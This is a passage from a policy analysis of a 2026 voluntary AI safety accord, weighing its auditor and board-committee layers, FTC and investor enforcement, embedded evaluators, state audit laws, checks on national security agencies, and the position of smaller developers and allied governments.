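1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
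2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the first three layers and makes sure the company acts on them.

According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the auditor assesses whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The company decides what is intended, so if it designs a filter to stop 60 percent of dangerous requests and it does, the auditor can truthfully report that the filter works. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies remain free to define the scope of their own oversight. The accord also does not say that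 the auditor may read training records or staff messages.

Each company chooses its own auditor, and Business Standard points out that the accord provides for neither a government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. A company can therefore shop for a lenient auditor. Suppose four firms could do the work, and each has a 50 percent chance, independently of the others, of finding a serious fault. A company assigned one of them at random would have a 50 percent chance of a clean report, but that would rise to about 94 percent if the company could learn in advance what each would report and hire the most lenient.

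If the auditor finds a fault, the board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes it. The accord sets no deadline for fixes and does not require the company to stop using the model in the meantime. Neither the government nor the public has a right to the auditor's report. Directors could still take a bad report seriously, especially if they feared lawsuits, but they owe their duties to a company that may lose a great deal from a late launch.

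A former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for security risks, applied that committee's standards to the accord. By law, the committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The official's article in Homeland Security News Wire, *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, argues that a government lawyer would strike out the accord's key phrase, "we believe each company should", because nobody could show that a company had broken it. The criticism is fair, but it is slightly overstated because another sentence in the accord describes the companies as "committed to doing this".

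### Whether the FTC could enforce the pledge

That sentence matters because the FTC can act against deceptive business practices, which can include breaking a voluntary promise to customers. The commission would have to show that the promise was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to them. It would struggle to prove that a promise of "robust" controls was false, but could much more easily check whether a company had hired an independent auditor. It could therefore act against a company for lying about an audit, but probably not for passing a weak one. For a first deception of this kind, the FTC generally has to obtain an order, and it can seek fines only if the company violates that order.

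The FTC is investigating several leading developers for potentially unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). But Ferguson is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, whose members meet with the companies about carrying out the accord, so he could end up enforcing promises that his own colleagues negotiated. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, called self-regulation by large technology companies a "proven failure" and urged Congress to help regulate AI, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

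Investors may provide another check. A listed company that misleads shareholders about its audits can face securities lawsuits and action by the Securities and Exchange Commission. This now applies to Anthropic, which went public in November. But investors mainly care about losses to the company, so they may overlook risks to other people.

### What the signatories have done since

The accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3, task force members met representatives of the six signatories, with SpaceX attending for xAI, and the White House announced several dates, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

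| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has an auditor. The December statement describes the auditor's job as monitoring "model safety", which could be broader than checking whether controls work as intended. But the order is awkward, because companies are to hire auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards the auditors would use.

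Even if every company meets the dates, the public will learn only that the auditors exist. To judge the accord, outsiders would need to know what the auditors found and what the companies changed as a result.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that frontier developers let independent evaluators, from organizations such as METR, work inside their companies. The evaluators would have ongoing access, much like employees, to internal systems, training processes and safety practices, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Anthropic committed to do this without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. OpenAI's November agreement with four private assessors is a substantial step in that direction.

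An evaluator with this access can question which controls the company chose, whereas the accord's auditor only has to check that those controls work. The difference matters in cases like the ignored warnings at OpenAI. An auditor who tested a monitoring system in December would probably never see a warning that executives had dismissed in March. An evaluator who read internal messages and attended meetings might see it in time to object.

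Like the accord, the pledges depend on the company's consent. The company invites the evaluators and can later ask them to leave, and confidentiality terms may stop them from explaining why. An agreement could reduce this problem by letting evaluators report a serious danger to CAISI without the company's permission, and by requiring the company to announce when it ends their access. Evaluators who stay for years may also come to share the company's views, as resident government inspectors can.

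In its investigation, the FTC plans to demand information from METR as well as from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a newsletter article critical of the large developers. Such demands could uncover facts that confidentiality agreements would have kept from the public, but they could also lead companies to show their evaluators less. A rule that protected candid safety assessments but not evidence of deception would limit the damage, though lawyers would argue about which material the rule protected.

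In Amodei's later steps, competitors coordinate to slow development. Holland & Knight warn that courts could treat this as an illegal agreement to restrict output. A company that admits evaluators on its own avoids this problem, but the accord may raise it because its signatories promise to meet regularly to set standards. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination on the pace of development, according to Crowell & Moring.

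### Audits required by law

In Illinois, Senate Bill 315 makes safety audits mandatory for developers starting in 2028. The accord is only a promise, but this legal duty will still bind a developer if its leadership changes or its commercial position worsens.

But requiring an audit by law doesn't guarantee a good one. Like the accord, a law that only requires an auditor to confirm that a company follows its own plan leaves open whether the plan is adequate. The legislature has to define adequate controls or give someone else the power to do so. The choice of auditor matters just as much. California enacted laws in October 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. Validation can exclude incompetent auditors, but a company that chooses among the approved ones can still look for the most lenient. Assigning auditors at random would prevent this, but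 a company might get one who doesn't know its systems.

The Illinois audits will also start at least 15 months after the accord, which leaves time for the federal government to interfere. A presidential order established a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. Congress has been less willing to override the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI rules. The proposed FRONTIER Act would include independent evaluation at the federal level.

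Evaluators inside companies and a law could work well together. The evaluators could start now and learn what is worth measuring, and a later law could stop companies from sending them away. Delaying the law until the evaluators had solved every problem would leave companies in control of the evaluations.

### Checks on the agencies

The accord, the pledges and the state laws all concern companies. None of them would reveal whether the NSA applied its classified threshold fairly, or why one hospital network received a model before another. The checks that could reveal this differ mainly in who can see secret material.

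| Check | Can it use a secret threshold? | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to Congress | Yes, if cleared members and staff receive them | Question officials, change the law or withhold money | Members cannot discuss secret findings in public |
| Inspectors general | Usually | Examine files and compare decisions | They recommend changes but cannot order them |
| Courts | Sometimes, in private | Cancel an unlawful decision | Someone with a legal claim has to sue |
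| Published criteria | No | Let outsiders compare decisions with rules | Vague criteria permit almost any decision |
| Division of powers among agencies | Yes | Let one agency correct or block another | The president can direct most of them |

Reports to Congress would be most useful if they covered individual decisions. The quarterly reports that Egan and colleagues propose could list each model that officials tested, how long the review took, and every request officials made to the company. The requests matter most because an informal one may not be recorded anywhere else. Under NSPM-11, reports on contract exceptions go to two White House advisers. Sending copies to the intelligence committees would take almost no effort and would let people who don't work for the president see them.

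An inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, can check a secret rule without revealing it. For example, the NSA's inspector general could compare ten reviewed models and see whether those with similar scores received the same label. Before testing a model, the agency could also publish a digital fingerprint of the document that sets the threshold, to prove later that nobody changed the threshold after seeing the results. The fingerprint would not reveal the document's contents, but any change to the document would produce a different fingerprint.

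Inspectors general are vulnerable to the officials they inspect. The Defense Secretary can stop some investigations by the department's inspector general on national security grounds, but must then explain the decision to Congress. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

Courts can bring out facts, as they did in Anthropic's case, where Judge Lin could compare officials' stated reasons with their own emails and memos. They are less useful for choices officials make in secret. A hospital that never became a trusted partner may not know that officials considered it, and Executive Order 14409 creates no right to sue. A developer happy with a lenient review won't challenge it on the public's behalf.

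Publishing the criteria for choosing trusted partners is therefore more important than publishing the capability threshold, and the criteria that the Federation of American Scientists recommends would reveal few secrets. The choice of partners affects a growing number of organizations. Fortune reported in June that Anthropic had given another 150 organizations access to Mythos, adding them to a group that already included banks and big technology companies. Officials could also publish yearly totals of reviews, requests for limits and rejected partners. There are so few frontier developers that some totals would reveal which company they concerned, so officials might need to delay publication briefly.

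Dividing powers among agencies helps only if different people control them. The Super Intelligence Force concentrates that control. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and still calls the company a supply chain risk, helps lead it with Ferguson. Coordination can speed up a response to an emergency, but Anthropic now discusses its safety commitments with a body led partly by its opponent in a lawsuit and partly by the head of an agency that is investigating it. A safer arrangement would separate the officials who test models from those who buy them and those who punish their developers.

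Secret thresholds leave much of the checking to people inside the government, who need a safe way to object. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel in which someone has to resolve each complaint, not just record it. A representative could speak for the complainant to keep them anonymous. She suggests protecting staff who disclose information if they reasonably believe that doing so would make a catastrophe less likely, which is a lower standard than current law sets. She would also separate the team that measures risks from the one that manages them, since managers may be tempted to report success.

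She models urgent warnings on CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to get critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, it cut the usual delay from nine and a half hours to under an hour. As of 1979, any government official could write a CRITIC message, but only the NSA could send it on. An AI version would need a second route, because the NSA also decides which models are dangerous and a warning might be about one of its own mistakes.

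### Smaller developers and allied governments

Smaller developers have little part in any of these arrangements. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, argued in September that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules for AI behind an antitrust waiver. The newsletter AI Central makes a similar argument about the accord's suggestion that it may eventually make sense to turn its four layers into law. According to AI Central, every signatory already has all four, so such a law would mainly burden smaller companies and those that publish their models' weights.

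The December deadlines cast some doubt on that claim, since a company that already had a suitable auditor would not need a deadline for hiring one. The worry about a future law is still reasonable. An exemption for small companies would remove most of the burden, but small companies can also build dangerous models. It would be better to base the duty on what a model can do and to subsidize audits for developers that cannot afford them. Smaller developers could also have seats at the meetings where the signatories set standards, which would make it harder for the largest companies to tailor the standards to their own products.

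If American officials do not label a model as covered, an allied government that cannot see the threshold doesn't know whether the model scored far below it, scored just below it, or was never tested. Britain might learn more through its intelligence ties with the United States, but most countries have no comparable ties.

Published international standards would help allied governments more. At a 2026 meeting of the G7, a group of leading democratic economies, AI executives proposed a common framework in which governments and companies would share some of the oversight. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the offer if governments and civil society help write the standards and someone can enforce them. Otherwise, allied governments would mostly be endorsing standards that the companies had written for themselves. Standards that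 met those conditions would let a country without access to American secrets at least read what a model was supposed to do and ask for proof before allowing it into its hospitals or power grid.
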